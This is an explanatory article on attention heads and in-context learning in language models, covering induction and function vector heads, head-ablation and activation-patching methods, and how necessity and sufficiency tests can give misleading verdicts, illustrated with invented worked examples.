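# Which attention heads matter for in-context learning, and how head-ablation results can mislead

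## Attention heads, in-context learning and experiments that change a head's output

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the text "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", a capable model continues with "small", although nothing in the prompt states that the task is to give opposites. Much of the research into which parts of the model make this possible has focused on attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. A model with several billion parameters has hundreds of attention heads, sometimes more than a thousand.

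The main candidates are induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a token, and function vector heads, which carry a representation of the task. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared both kinds in 12 models and concluded that performance on tasks like the one above depends mainly on function vector heads. Both papers relied in part on disabling some heads and measuring what the model then gets wrong. The results of such experiments are much harder to interpret than the experiments are to run, and understanding why requires a rough picture of what a head does.

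### A running sum at every token

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word, arrow and comma counts as one token, the prompt about opposites has ten. At each position the model estimates how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next, so it predicts the answer to "big" at the tenth token, the final arrow.

For every position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds or tens of thousands of entries long. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a list of values that the model learned for that token in training. A stack of layers then adds to it. Each layer contains several attention heads working side by side and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer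 Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream, and describe it as simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, layer ℓ updates the vector at the last token like this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector from the layer below, $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that Todd and colleagues used heavily, has 28 layers with 16 heads each. After the last layer, the vector at the final arrow is therefore the sum of one embedding, 28 MLP outputs and 448 head outputs.

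Each head adds its own term to the running sum, so an experimenter can remove one term without directly changing the other 447. The other heads in the same layer are unaffected. But every later layer takes the running sum as its input, so a change to a head in layer 10 can also change what layers 11 to 28 add.

### What one head adds

At the start, the vector at the final arrow holds information about an arrow but nothing about "big", "hot" or "cold". The MLPs cannot add this information because they work on one position at a time, so anything the model uses from the rest of the prompt has to reach the last position through attention heads.

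Elhage and colleagues describe the work of a head in three steps. The head multiplies the residual stream at each position by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a value vector for that position. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors, using its attention weights. Last, it multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, which turns the result into a vector of the right length to join the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, put the three steps into one formula for what a head adds at position $i$:

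$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The vector $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters the layer. The sum runs only over the current position and earlier ones, because the model cannot look ahead. $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of its attention that the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The head computes them by comparing a query vector from position $i$ with a key vector from each position $j$:

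$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

In this formula, $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, often 64 or 128, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. The attention weights change with every prompt, even though all four matrices stay fixed after training.

Textbooks often describe the results of a layer's attention heads as being joined end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block, and adding the products. Without this equivalence, it would be unclear what "the output of one head" meant.

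### Logits, log-probabilities and nats

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each product is a logit, a raw score for that token as the next one. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of token $y$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so only differences between logits matter.

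Suppose only three tokens have any real chance of following "big →", with logits of 4 for "small", 3 for "large" and 1 for "tall". (These numbers, like the others for this prompt, are invented to show the arithmetic.) "Small" then gets a probability of about 71 percent, "large" about 26 percent and "tall" the rest.

Researchers often work with the natural logarithm of the probability instead. For "small" it is ln 0.705, or −0.35. The model's loss on that token is the negative of this value, 0.35 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and a loss of 1 nat means that the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/e, about 37 percent. Differences between logits are also measured in nats. The logit for "small" is 1 nat higher than the logit for "large", so "small" is e, or about 2.7, times as probable.

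Since the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is a multiplication, each head's share of a logit can be worked out separately. Take an imaginary head that attends, from the final arrow, mostly to the two example answers:

| Position attended to | Attention weight | Effect on the logit of "small" at full weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cold" | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| "short" | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
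| all other positions | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 1.50 |

The head supplies 1.5 of the 4 points for "small", and the rest of the model supplies 2.5. Models normalise the final vector before unembedding it, as the output formula in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) shows. This scales the vector by a factor that depends on its overall size, so the shares add up exactly only if we treat that factor as a constant.

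### Two quantities called in-context learning

The prompt about opposites is an example of few-shot learning, in which a model sees a few solved cases and then a new query. The natural way to score it is few-shot accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model's top choice is the right answer:

$$\text{few-shot accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i\big]$$

$N$ is the number of prompts, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer to the query in prompt $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct answer. The bracket equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Yin and Steinhardt used ten solved pairs per prompt and averaged over 19 tasks, with 100 prompts per task.

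Todd and colleagues collected queries from six tasks, including finding opposites, that GPT-J answered correctly when given ten examples. It answered only 5.5 percent of these queries correctly with no examples, but 39.1 percent with ten examples whose answers had been shuffled, so that "hot" might be paired with "short". The shuffled examples evidently helped a good deal, perhaps because they still showed what kind of word should come next. A head can therefore matter for few-shot accuracy even if it has nothing to do with the relation between a word and its opposite.

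The other quantity involves no task at all. In ordinary text, later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones, because the model has more to go on; *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that loss falls roughly as a power law in the token's position. Olsson and colleagues took this improvement as their definition of in-context learning, on the ground that it is more general than any chosen set of tasks. They measured it by comparing two positions, and Yin and Steinhardt call the result the token-loss difference:

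$$\text{token-loss difference} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big(L_{50}^{(k)} - L_{500}^{(k)}\big), \qquad L_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

$M$ is the number of texts and $L_t$ is the loss on token $t$. If the average loss is 3.2 nats at token 50 and 2.7 at token 500, the difference is 0.5 nats. Olsson and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order, so a better score in their paper is more negative. They say they chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. Token 500 is near the end of a 512-token context, and the first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify a text's language and document type.

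The two measures can disagree. Yin and Steinhardt use "in-context learning" to mean only few-shot performance, as does most of the literature.

### Replacing a head's output

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews evidence against judging a head's importance by where it attends. In some experiments, very different attention patterns produced identical predictions. In others, heads with high average attention weights were dispensable. Attention patterns can suggest what a head does, but finding out whether the model depends on it requires changing the head's output and observing the effect.

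Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt.

That last method is a form of activation patching, in which an internal activation from the model's run on a source prompt is copied into its run on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that experimenters can choose which information to disturb by choosing the source prompt. Using "hot → short, tall → cold, big →" keeps the words and layout the same and changes only which answer is paired with which question. An unrelated sentence would change the words, layout and pairing all at once.

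To zero-ablate the imaginary head, the experimenter first runs the model on the intact prompt and records logits of 4 for "small", 3 for "large" and 1 for "tall". The experimenter then runs the same prompt again, but replaces the head's output at the final arrow with zeros and lets the remaining layers compute as usual on the altered sum. If those layers add what they added before, the logit for "small" loses the head's contribution of 1.5 and drops to 2.5, below the logit for "large". The probability of "small" falls from 71 to 35 percent, and the loss on it rises from 0.35 to about 1.06 nats. The model now answers "large", so few-shot accuracy on this one prompt goes from 1 to 0.

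But later layers may change what they add. Suppose a later head responds to the altered sum by adding one point to the logit for "small". That logit is then 3.5, "small" still beats "large", and accuracy doesn't change. The ablated head's direct effect, the part that passes straight from its output to the logits, is 1.5 points in both cases. An ordinary ablation measures the head's total effect, which also includes every reaction of later components. The total effect is 1.5 points when later layers add what they did before and 0.5 when the later head compensates.

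In practice, experimenters repeat the procedure over many prompts and often remove many heads together. Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1 and 20 percent of a model's heads at a time. At any scale, the central question is what we can infer about a removed head when accuracy falls and when it doesn't.

A fall shows that the model's correct answers depended on the head's output, on those prompts and with that replacement, but not what the output was for. The head might represent the task of giving opposites, or it might have brought the word "big" to the final arrow, which almost any task with a query would need. Or the replacement vector might have been so unlike the head's normal output that it disrupted later layers that didn't need the head's information.

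The absence of a fall is even weaker evidence. Kadem and Zheng describe two components that perform the same function. Removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large one, so a search that tests heads one at a time would dismiss the pair. This case is plausible, since in 2019 Michel and colleagues tested all 144 heads of BERT, an earlier transformer model, one by one and found that most contributed very little to performance. The effect can also be small because later layers make up the loss, as in the second version of the example, or because the margin was wide enough to absorb it. If the imaginary head had supplied 0.8 points instead of 1.5, "small" would have kept its lead over "large" without any compensation from other components. Kadem and Zheng conclude that when components interact like this, a head's importance depends on which other components are present.

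## How candidate heads are found

Testing heads one at a time can miss a pair that share a function, but nobody can test every combination. Pythia 6.9B, one of the models Yin and Steinhardt studied, has 1,024 attention heads, and there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them. Researchers therefore score every head first, then experiment on the heads that score highest.

The common scores measure different things. The induction score measures where a head attends. Direct logit attribution and the task-recognition and task-learning scores measure what it writes to the residual stream. The function vector score measures how the answer changes when the head's output changes, and attribution patching estimates the same kind of effect with much less compute. A head can therefore rank near the top on one score and near the bottom on another without either ranking being wrong.

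### The induction score

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, which they call prefix matching. Its output must also raise the logit of the token it attends to, which they call copying. The tokens are random so that only the repetition, and not knowledge of ordinary language, can help the model predict the next one.

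Yin and Steinhardt's induction score measures prefix matching alone. They draw 50 random tokens, write the sequence out twice and examine the attention weights in the second copy. Position 50 + i holds the second copy of token i, so a perfect induction head at that position would give all its attention to position i + 1:

$$S_I = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{50+i,\;i+1}$$

Dividing by 50 keeps the score between 0 and 1. Yin and Steinhardt average it over 1,000 random sequences.

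A three-token version is small enough to work through. Take the sequence "lamp river seven lamp river seven", and suppose that a head has these attention weights:

| Token in the second copy | What followed its earlier copy | Attention to that token |
|---|---|---|
| "lamp" | "river" | 0.9 |
| "river" | "seven" | 0.8 |
| "seven" | the second "lamp" | 0.4 |
| Average | | 0.7 |

The head's score is 0.7. A head that spread its attention evenly over the available positions would score about 0.21 on this short sequence and about 0.014 on the full test with 50 tokens.

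A head could score 1 and still fail Olsson and colleagues' definition if it attends to the right token but writes something unrelated to it. Elhage and colleagues checked for copying separately in small models. They multiplied the embedding, value, output and unembedding matrices to get a table of how much attending to any one token raises or lowers the logit of every token. They summarised the table by its eigenvalues, which are mostly positive when tokens tend to raise their own logits. This test is imperfect because, as they point out, a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still contain tokens that lower their own logits.

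### The circuit behind an induction head

An induction head relies on information from another head. At the second "lamp", it needs to attend to "river", but the word "river" itself doesn't indicate that "lamp" came before it. Elhage and colleagues worked out how the other head supplies this information.

In a text where "lamp river" is followed later by a second "lamp", two heads together can predict "river" as the next token. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before. At "river", it attends to "lamp" and adds a vector to the residual stream that encodes "lamp" as the previous token. In a later layer, the induction head computes its key for "river" from this updated residual stream, so the key also encodes the previous token. At the second "lamp", the induction head's query matches that key, and the head attends to "river". Its value and output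 matrices then copy "river" forward, which raises the logit for "river" as the next token. If the current token has no earlier copy, the induction head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

The circuit needs two layers because heads in the same layer receive the same input and can't use each other's output. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with two attention layers but none in models with one. In the two-layer model they examined most closely, several induction heads appeared to depend on a single previous-token head. That head would get an induction score close to zero because it always attends one step back. Ranking heads by induction score therefore identifies only the second half of the circuit.

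At the final arrow in the few-shot opposites prompt, "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", an induction head attends to the tokens that followed the earlier arrows, "cold" and "short". Literal copying would raise the logits of those two words. This might help the model predict an adjective, but it would not supply the answer, "small", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues suggested that in large models the same circuits also match more loosely, so that a similar earlier token leads to a similar continuation. The induction score can't test this idea because it is measured on random tokens, which contain only exact repeats.

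### The function vector score

Todd and colleagues started from the task instead of an attention pattern. They used a three-step method to find which heads carry information that the model loses when the examples in its prompt no longer make sense.

The first step is to run the model on many prompts for a task $t$ and average each head's output at the last token. Todd and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly. For head $h$ and a set of prompts $P_t$, the average is

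$$\bar a_h^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t} a_h(p)$$

The prompts contain different words but the same task, so averaging should blur the particular words and keep whatever the outputs have in common.

The second step is to shuffle the example answers, giving a corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ such as "hot → short, tall → cold, big →". The third is to run the model on the corrupted prompt twice, once as it is and once with the head's output replaced by its average. The score is the gain in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

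$$S_{FV}(h \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_h := \bar a_h^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. If "small" has a probability of 0.20 after the shuffled examples and 0.26 once the average is in place, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Because the score is computed from the model's output probability, it measures the head's total effect, both direct and indirect.

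Yin and Steinhardt averaged the score over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each, which favours heads that help a little with every task. A head that adds 0.30 to the correct answer's probability on one task and nothing on the other 36 would average about 0.008, while a head that adds 0.02 on all 37 would average 0.02. The first head would rank lower even though it matters far more for its one task. For their ablation experiments, Yin and Steinhardt computed the scores from only 26 of the tasks and kept the other 11 for testing, so that they would not select and judge heads on the same tasks.

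The comparison with a shuffled prompt also affects which heads score highly. A head that conveys only what kind of word should come next will have much the same output on intact and shuffled prompts, so swapping one output for the other will change little, and the head will score close to zero however much the model relies on it. A head that brings the query to the final arrow could score even lower. Its output depends on the query, and the average replaces its output for "big" with a mixture of its outputs for all the queries. Inserting that mixture could make "small" less likely, which would give the head a negative score even though the model needs the query to answer.

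In GPT-J, the ten heads with the highest scores were mostly in the early-middle layers. At the last token, they attended mainly to the example answers ("cold" and "short" in the prompt about opposites), which is where an induction head would attend. But when Todd and colleagues gave these heads other texts with repeated tokens, not all of them showed the induction pattern. For each task, Todd and colleagues added the top heads' average outputs together to get a single vector, the function vector, which they could then add to a prompt with no examples.

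Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found something similar at about the same time without selecting any heads. They ran a model on a few examples followed by a dummy query, such as "plum", and copied the entire residual stream from a middle layer at the final arrow. They then put this vector in the same place in a run with only the real query and an arrow. Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80 to 90 percent of their usual few-shot accuracy, compared with 10 to 20 percent when they saw the query alone. This is good evidence that a middle-layer vector can hold enough information to specify simple tasks. It doesn't identify the heads that put the information there, since the residual stream is the sum of everything earlier layers added. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector forms as a weighted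 combination of the examples, but describes the mechanism as poorly understood.

### Direct logit attribution

The function vector score requires a new run of the model for every head and every prompt. Direct logit attribution needs only one run per prompt. It multiplies the output that a head has already produced by the answer's column of the unembedding matrix. This gives the head's share of the answer's logit, such as the 1.5 points that the imaginary head supplied for "small":

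$$\mathrm{DLA}_y(h) = w_y \cdot a_h$$

Here $w_y$ is the column for token $y$, and $a_h$ is the head's output at the last position. Elhage and colleagues used the same calculation to show what an induction head contributed at each word of a text.

Normalisation aside, the result is the head's direct effect, so a head that works entirely through later layers gets a score of zero. The previous-token head is an example, because its output at "river" helps another head to attend and needn't raise the logit of any useful word. Function vector heads may be another example. Todd and colleagues found that adding function vectors had strong effects in early or middle layers and much weaker effects in late layers. They took this as a sign that the vector triggers further computation instead of directly making an answer more likely.

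A large contribution to the correct answer's logit can also be misleading. If a head adds 1.5 to the logits of both "small" and "large", it doesn't help the model choose between them. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, raise this objection to earlier work that used direct logit attribution on multiple-choice questions. Their second objection concerns heads that identify the set of possible answers. Such a head may raise the logits of one pair of labels but not another, even when the task is the same. For example, a sentiment task might use "positive" and "negative" in one prompt and "favourable" and "unfavourable" in another.

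### Task-recognition and task-learning scores

Yang and colleagues designed two scores to deal with these problems. The scores are based on a distinction between task recognition (working out the possible labels) and task learning (working out which label goes with which input). With task recognition alone, a model given a sentiment task would answer "positive" or "negative" but would be right only by chance.

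Each label has an unembedding vector. Together, the vectors span a subspace, meaning all the directions that can be made by combining them. With two labels, this is a flat plane inside a space of several thousand dimensions. The task-recognition score is the length of the part of a head's output that lies in the subspace:

$$\mathrm{TR}(h) = \big\lVert \operatorname{Proj}_{\mathbb{Y}}\, a_h \big\rVert$$

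$\mathbb{Y}$ is the set of labels, and $\operatorname{Proj}_{\mathbb{Y}}$ removes the part of the output that lies outside the labels' subspace. Yang and colleagues argue that related words tend to share a subspace, so the score should also identify heads that promote labels not used in the prompt.

The task-learning score measures how far the output favours the correct label $y^*$ over the others, relative to the length of its projection:

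$$\mathrm{TL}(h) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a_h \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\big\lVert \operatorname{Proj}_{\mathbb{Y}}\, a_h \big\rVert}$$

The calculation is easy to follow in three dimensions. Let the vector for "positive", the correct label, be (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "negative" be (0, 1, 0). The first two entries of a head's output then lie in the label subspace, and the third lies outside it. Four invented heads get these scores:

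| Head | Output | Points for "positive" | Points for "negative" | Task recognition | Task learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.63 |
| B | (0.3, 0.1, 5) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| C | (3, 3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| D | (2, −2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

Direct logit attribution for "positive" ranks heads A and C equally, both above head D. The task-learning score ranks D first and puts C last because C raises the logits of both labels equally. Head C has the highest task-recognition score.

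Heads A and B have the same task-learning score although A contributes ten times as much to the gap between the labels. The score divides by the length of the projection, which removes the effect of size, so a head that contributes almost nothing can rank as high as one that determines the answer. The task-recognition score is the length of the projection alone, so it ignores the rest of the output. If the third entry of head A's output were 20 instead of 2, its score would still be 3.16, even though most of its output would lie outside the label subspace. Yang and colleagues intend the score to find heads whose outputs concentrate in that subspace, and they support it with a theorem. But the probability in the theorem depends on the projection's length as a share of the whole output, not on its length alone.

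Yang and colleagues compute both scores from the first 50 queries of each dataset, sum them over the prompts, and select the top 3 percent of heads. Most of their datasets are classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, which suit the method because the correct answer is always one of the labels in the examples. The prompt about opposites is less suitable because "small" isn't among the answers that define the subspace, although they also report experiments on free-form generation. Like direct logit attribution, both scores compare a head's output directly with the unembedding vectors, so they don't capture the output's effects through later layers.

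### Attribution patching

Activation patching does account for the resulting changes in later layers, but it requires a lot of computation. Computing exact function vector scores for every head in Pythia 6.9B, over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each, takes almost 3.8 million altered runs. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a way to estimate the effect of patching every head from three passes through the model. Two are ordinary runs, one on the intact prompt and one on the corrupted prompt. The third is a backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

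A gradient gives the rate at which some result, such as the logit difference between "small" and "large", would change if each entry of a head's output changed slightly. Attribution patching multiplies this rate by the actual difference between the head's outputs in the two runs:

$$\hat I(h) = \big(a_h^{\text{clean}} - a_h^{\text{corrupted}}\big)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_h}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

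Here $m$ is the chosen result. Suppose a head's output had only two entries, (2, 1) in the intact run and (0.5, 1) in the corrupted run, and the gradient was (0.4, −0.2). The first entry differs by 1.5 and the second is the same in both runs, so the estimated effect of copying the intact output into the corrupted run is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 nats. One backward pass gives the gradients for all heads. Nanda estimated that for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, this method would be about 30,000 times faster than patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt.

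The estimate assumes that the result changes at a constant rate from one output to the other, which is more plausible for small changes than for large ones. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to work out who received an object, Nanda found that the method approximated real patching well for the outputs of single heads, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two situations in which the method misses important components. One arises when a head's attention is saturated, with nearly all of it on one position. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first scores 6 higher before the softmax, which gives it an attention weight of 0.998. A patch that lowers the first score by 8, leaving it 2 below the second, would cut that weight to 0.12. The linear estimate predicts a drop of only 0.02, because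 the softmax curve is almost flat at the original scores, with a slope of about 0.0025. Kramár and colleagues saw this problem mainly when they patched queries and keys. It could presumably also cause the method to miss a previous-token head, whose output affects the answer by changing an induction head's keys.

The other situation arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 points to the correct answer and later layers respond by taking away 1.9, so its total effect is 0.1. If the approximation overstates the later layers' response by 5 percent, the estimate falls to 0.005, one twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia-12B whose direct effect was 12 times its total effect, and the basic method had badly underestimated it.

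They propose a remedy for each problem. For queries and keys, they recalculate the softmax exactly and use the linear approximation only for what follows. For cancellation, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, so that a component stands out if its effects stop cancelling when any one layer is blocked. This takes a backward pass for every layer, but still far less computation than patching every component.

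Nanda recommends using attribution patching to draw up a shortlist of heads and real patching to check it, as do Kramár and colleagues. The check removes heads whose effects attribution patching overestimated, but it can't recover heads that never made the shortlist, so Kramár and colleagues worry more about false negatives than false positives. They also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on how large an effect they are likely to have missed.

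The method has several variants. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply it to the connections between components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use two more recent versions. One averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and intact inputs. This should help with saturation, because in the softmax example the average slope over the interval is more than 40 times the slope at the start. The other replaces the gradient with a different signal that passes backwards through the layers. The two versions' rankings agree only weakly.

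### From a ranking to a set of heads

All of these methods rank heads by scoring each one individually on prompts that the experimenter has chosen. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked heads by Todd and colleagues' causal measure and also by how consistently their outputs represented the same concept when the prompt's format changed. Both kinds of head tended to be in similar layers, but the top 20 heads on each list had almost no members in common. A head that helps to restore the correct answer therefore needn't be one of the heads that represent the concept most consistently. The causal ranking itself was fairly robust, since copying outputs from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones picked out the same function vector heads.

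An experimenter also has to decide how many heads to count as function vector heads or induction heads before removing them. Todd and colleagues used ten heads in GPT-J, about 2 percent of the total, and increased the number roughly in proportion for larger models, to 100 heads in Llama 2 70B. Yin and Steinhardt followed them in taking the top 2 percent, to separate the heads of interest from the many that contribute little to either function. Yang and colleagues took 3 percent. Li and Subramani tried five cut-offs between 1 and 30 percent, counting MLP blocks as well as heads.

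The scores give no clear reason to choose one of these numbers over another. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, most heads had function vector scores near zero, and the rest formed a long tail of higher values. This supports studying a small minority of heads, but the tail has no obvious cutoff. A fixed percentage also selects different numbers of heads in different models. Two percent is about 20 heads in Pythia 6.9B and one head in the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, which has 48 heads.

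The cut-off also affects how a head is classified. For example, a head might rank in the top 1.5 percent by function vector score and the top 2.5 percent by induction score. With a 2 percent cut-off it counts only as a function vector head, but with a 3 percent cut-off it counts as both, so an experiment that removes all the induction heads will remove it too.

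## Necessary heads and sufficient heads

A high score only makes a head a candidate. In a removal test, an experimenter spoils the head's output in a run on an intact prompt and checks whether the model still gets the answer, to learn whether the head is necessary. In a restoration test, the experimenter puts the head's intact output into a run on a corrupted prompt and checks whether the answer comes back, to learn whether the head is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda call these procedures noising and denoising, and stress that they are not symmetric.

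### Defining the two terms

Neither word means anything until we have chosen some prompts, a way of corrupting them and a measure of performance. Take a collection of prompt pairs, each with an intact prompt $p$ and a corrupted version $\tilde p$, and let $m$ be a measure such as accuracy or the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. For a set of heads $H$, which may contain only one head, the two effects are

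$$\text{removal effect}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,m(p) - m(p \mid a_H := a_H(\tilde p))\,\big]$$

$$\text{restoration effect}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,m(\tilde p \mid a_H := a_H(p)) - m(\tilde p)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs. The expression $a_H := a_H(\tilde p)$ means that we replace the output of every head in $H$ with its output on the corrupted prompt, while later components outside $H$ recompute their outputs.

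We can compare both effects with the gap in performance between the intact and corrupted prompts, $\mathbb{E}[m(p) - m(\tilde p)]$. The set is necessary if its removal effect is about as large as this gap, and sufficient if its restoration effect is about that large. In practice, necessity and sufficiency are matters of degree, so researchers have to pick a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda give 90 percent of the model's performance as an example.

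By these definitions, the function vector score is a restoration test on a single head, except that it inserts the head's average output instead of its output on one particular prompt. Mean ablation is a removal test that also inserts an average output.

Like the function vector score, both tests miss heads that behave the same way on the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, copying outputs between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can't identify the heads that make the model answer with a country.

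### AND circuits and OR circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use a small imaginary circuit to show how tests for necessity and sufficiency can give different results. Two heads, A and B, each send a signal to a later component, C, and only C affects the output directly. C needs both signals in an AND circuit, but either one is enough in an OR circuit.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the logit for "small" is 2 nats above the logit for "large" on the intact opposites prompt, and 1 nat below it on the shuffled prompt. The 3-nat difference comes entirely from C. The logit difference in each run is then:

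| Run | AND circuit | OR circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Intact prompt | 2 | 2 |
| Intact prompt, A spoiled | −1 | 2 |
| Intact prompt, B spoiled | −1 | 2 |
| Intact prompt, A and B spoiled | −1 | −1 |
| Intact prompt, C spoiled | −1 | −1 |
| Shuffled prompt | −1 | −1 |
| Shuffled prompt, A restored | −1 | 2 |
| Shuffled prompt, B restored | −1 | 2 |
| Shuffled prompt, A and B restored | 2 | 2 |
| Shuffled prompt, C restored | 2 | 2 |

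Head A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND circuit, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR circuit, so neither property implies the other. Removing components one at a time finds all three parts of the AND circuit but only C in the OR circuit. Restoring them one at a time finds all three parts of the OR circuit but only C in the AND circuit.

The two tests give different results because the effect of A depends on B. If an intact signal is 1 and a corrupted one is 0, C contributes $3AB$ nats in the AND circuit and $3(A + B - AB)$ in the OR circuit. Switching A from 0 to 1 therefore adds $3B$ nats in the AND circuit and $3(1 - B)$ in the OR circuit. In a removal test B is intact, so $B = 1$ and the effect of A is 3 nats in the AND circuit and 0 in the OR circuit. In a restoration test B is corrupted, so $B = 0$ and the effect is 0 nats in the AND circuit and 3 in the OR circuit.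 If the signals were additive, with 1.5 nats from each, both tests would give 1.5 nats for A regardless of B.

One line about the OR circuit in Heimersheim and Nanda's paper has "denoising" where the argument requires "noising", but their conclusion agrees with the calculation here.

Both kinds of circuit occur in real models. An induction head that depends on an earlier previous-token head is AND-like, because the pair fails if either one fails. Backup heads, which take over when another head stops working, are OR-like.

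### How the corrupted prompt changes the verdict

Another of Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary circuits completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, removal tests find the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Restoration tests on single components find only the neuron.

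The neuron passes the restoration test because its intact output already contains the head's result, so passing doesn't show that the neuron could produce the behaviour by itself. To confirm that a circuit is complete, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend spoiling everything outside it and checking that the behaviour remains. The neuron would fail this stricter test because, with the head and both embeddings spoiled, it would receive no useful input.

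They also suggest corrupting one word at a time. Working through their circuit gives three different verdicts on the same previous-token head:

| Corrupted prompt | Spoiling the head on the intact prompt | Restoring the head on the corrupted prompt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | "Prize" is lost | No recovery | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Random word, then "Peace" | "Prize" is lost | "Prize" returns | Necessary and sufficient |
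| "Nobel", then random word | No change | No recovery | Neither |

In the last row the head copies "Nobel" in both runs, so swapping its outputs changes nothing. The circuit is the same in all three rows. A claim that a head is necessary or sufficient is therefore incomplete without the corrupted prompt used to test it.

### Why testing heads one at a time miscounts them

In the AND circuit, removing either A or B alone raises the loss by 3 nats, and so does removing both. Adding the two single-head results gives 6 nats, which counts the same increase twice. In the OR circuit, removing either head alone doesn't change the loss, but removing both raises it by 3 nats, an increase that single-head tests miss. Testing heads one at a time therefore overstates the importance of heads that act jointly and understates the importance of heads that duplicate one another.

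Restoration tests have the opposite problem. The function vector score, which tests heads by restoring them one at a time, favours heads that can each supply the task signal alone and can overlook heads that help only in combination. The top 20 heads by this score might include many heads that carry the same signal and none of the heads that have to work together.

Running both tests on every head doesn't solve the problem. Suppose C needs a signal from a third head, D, and also a signal from either A or B. Removing D breaks the behaviour, but removing A or B doesn't, because the other still supplies the signal. Restoring any of the three alone does nothing. So A and B fail both tests, although the model can't do the task without at least one of them.

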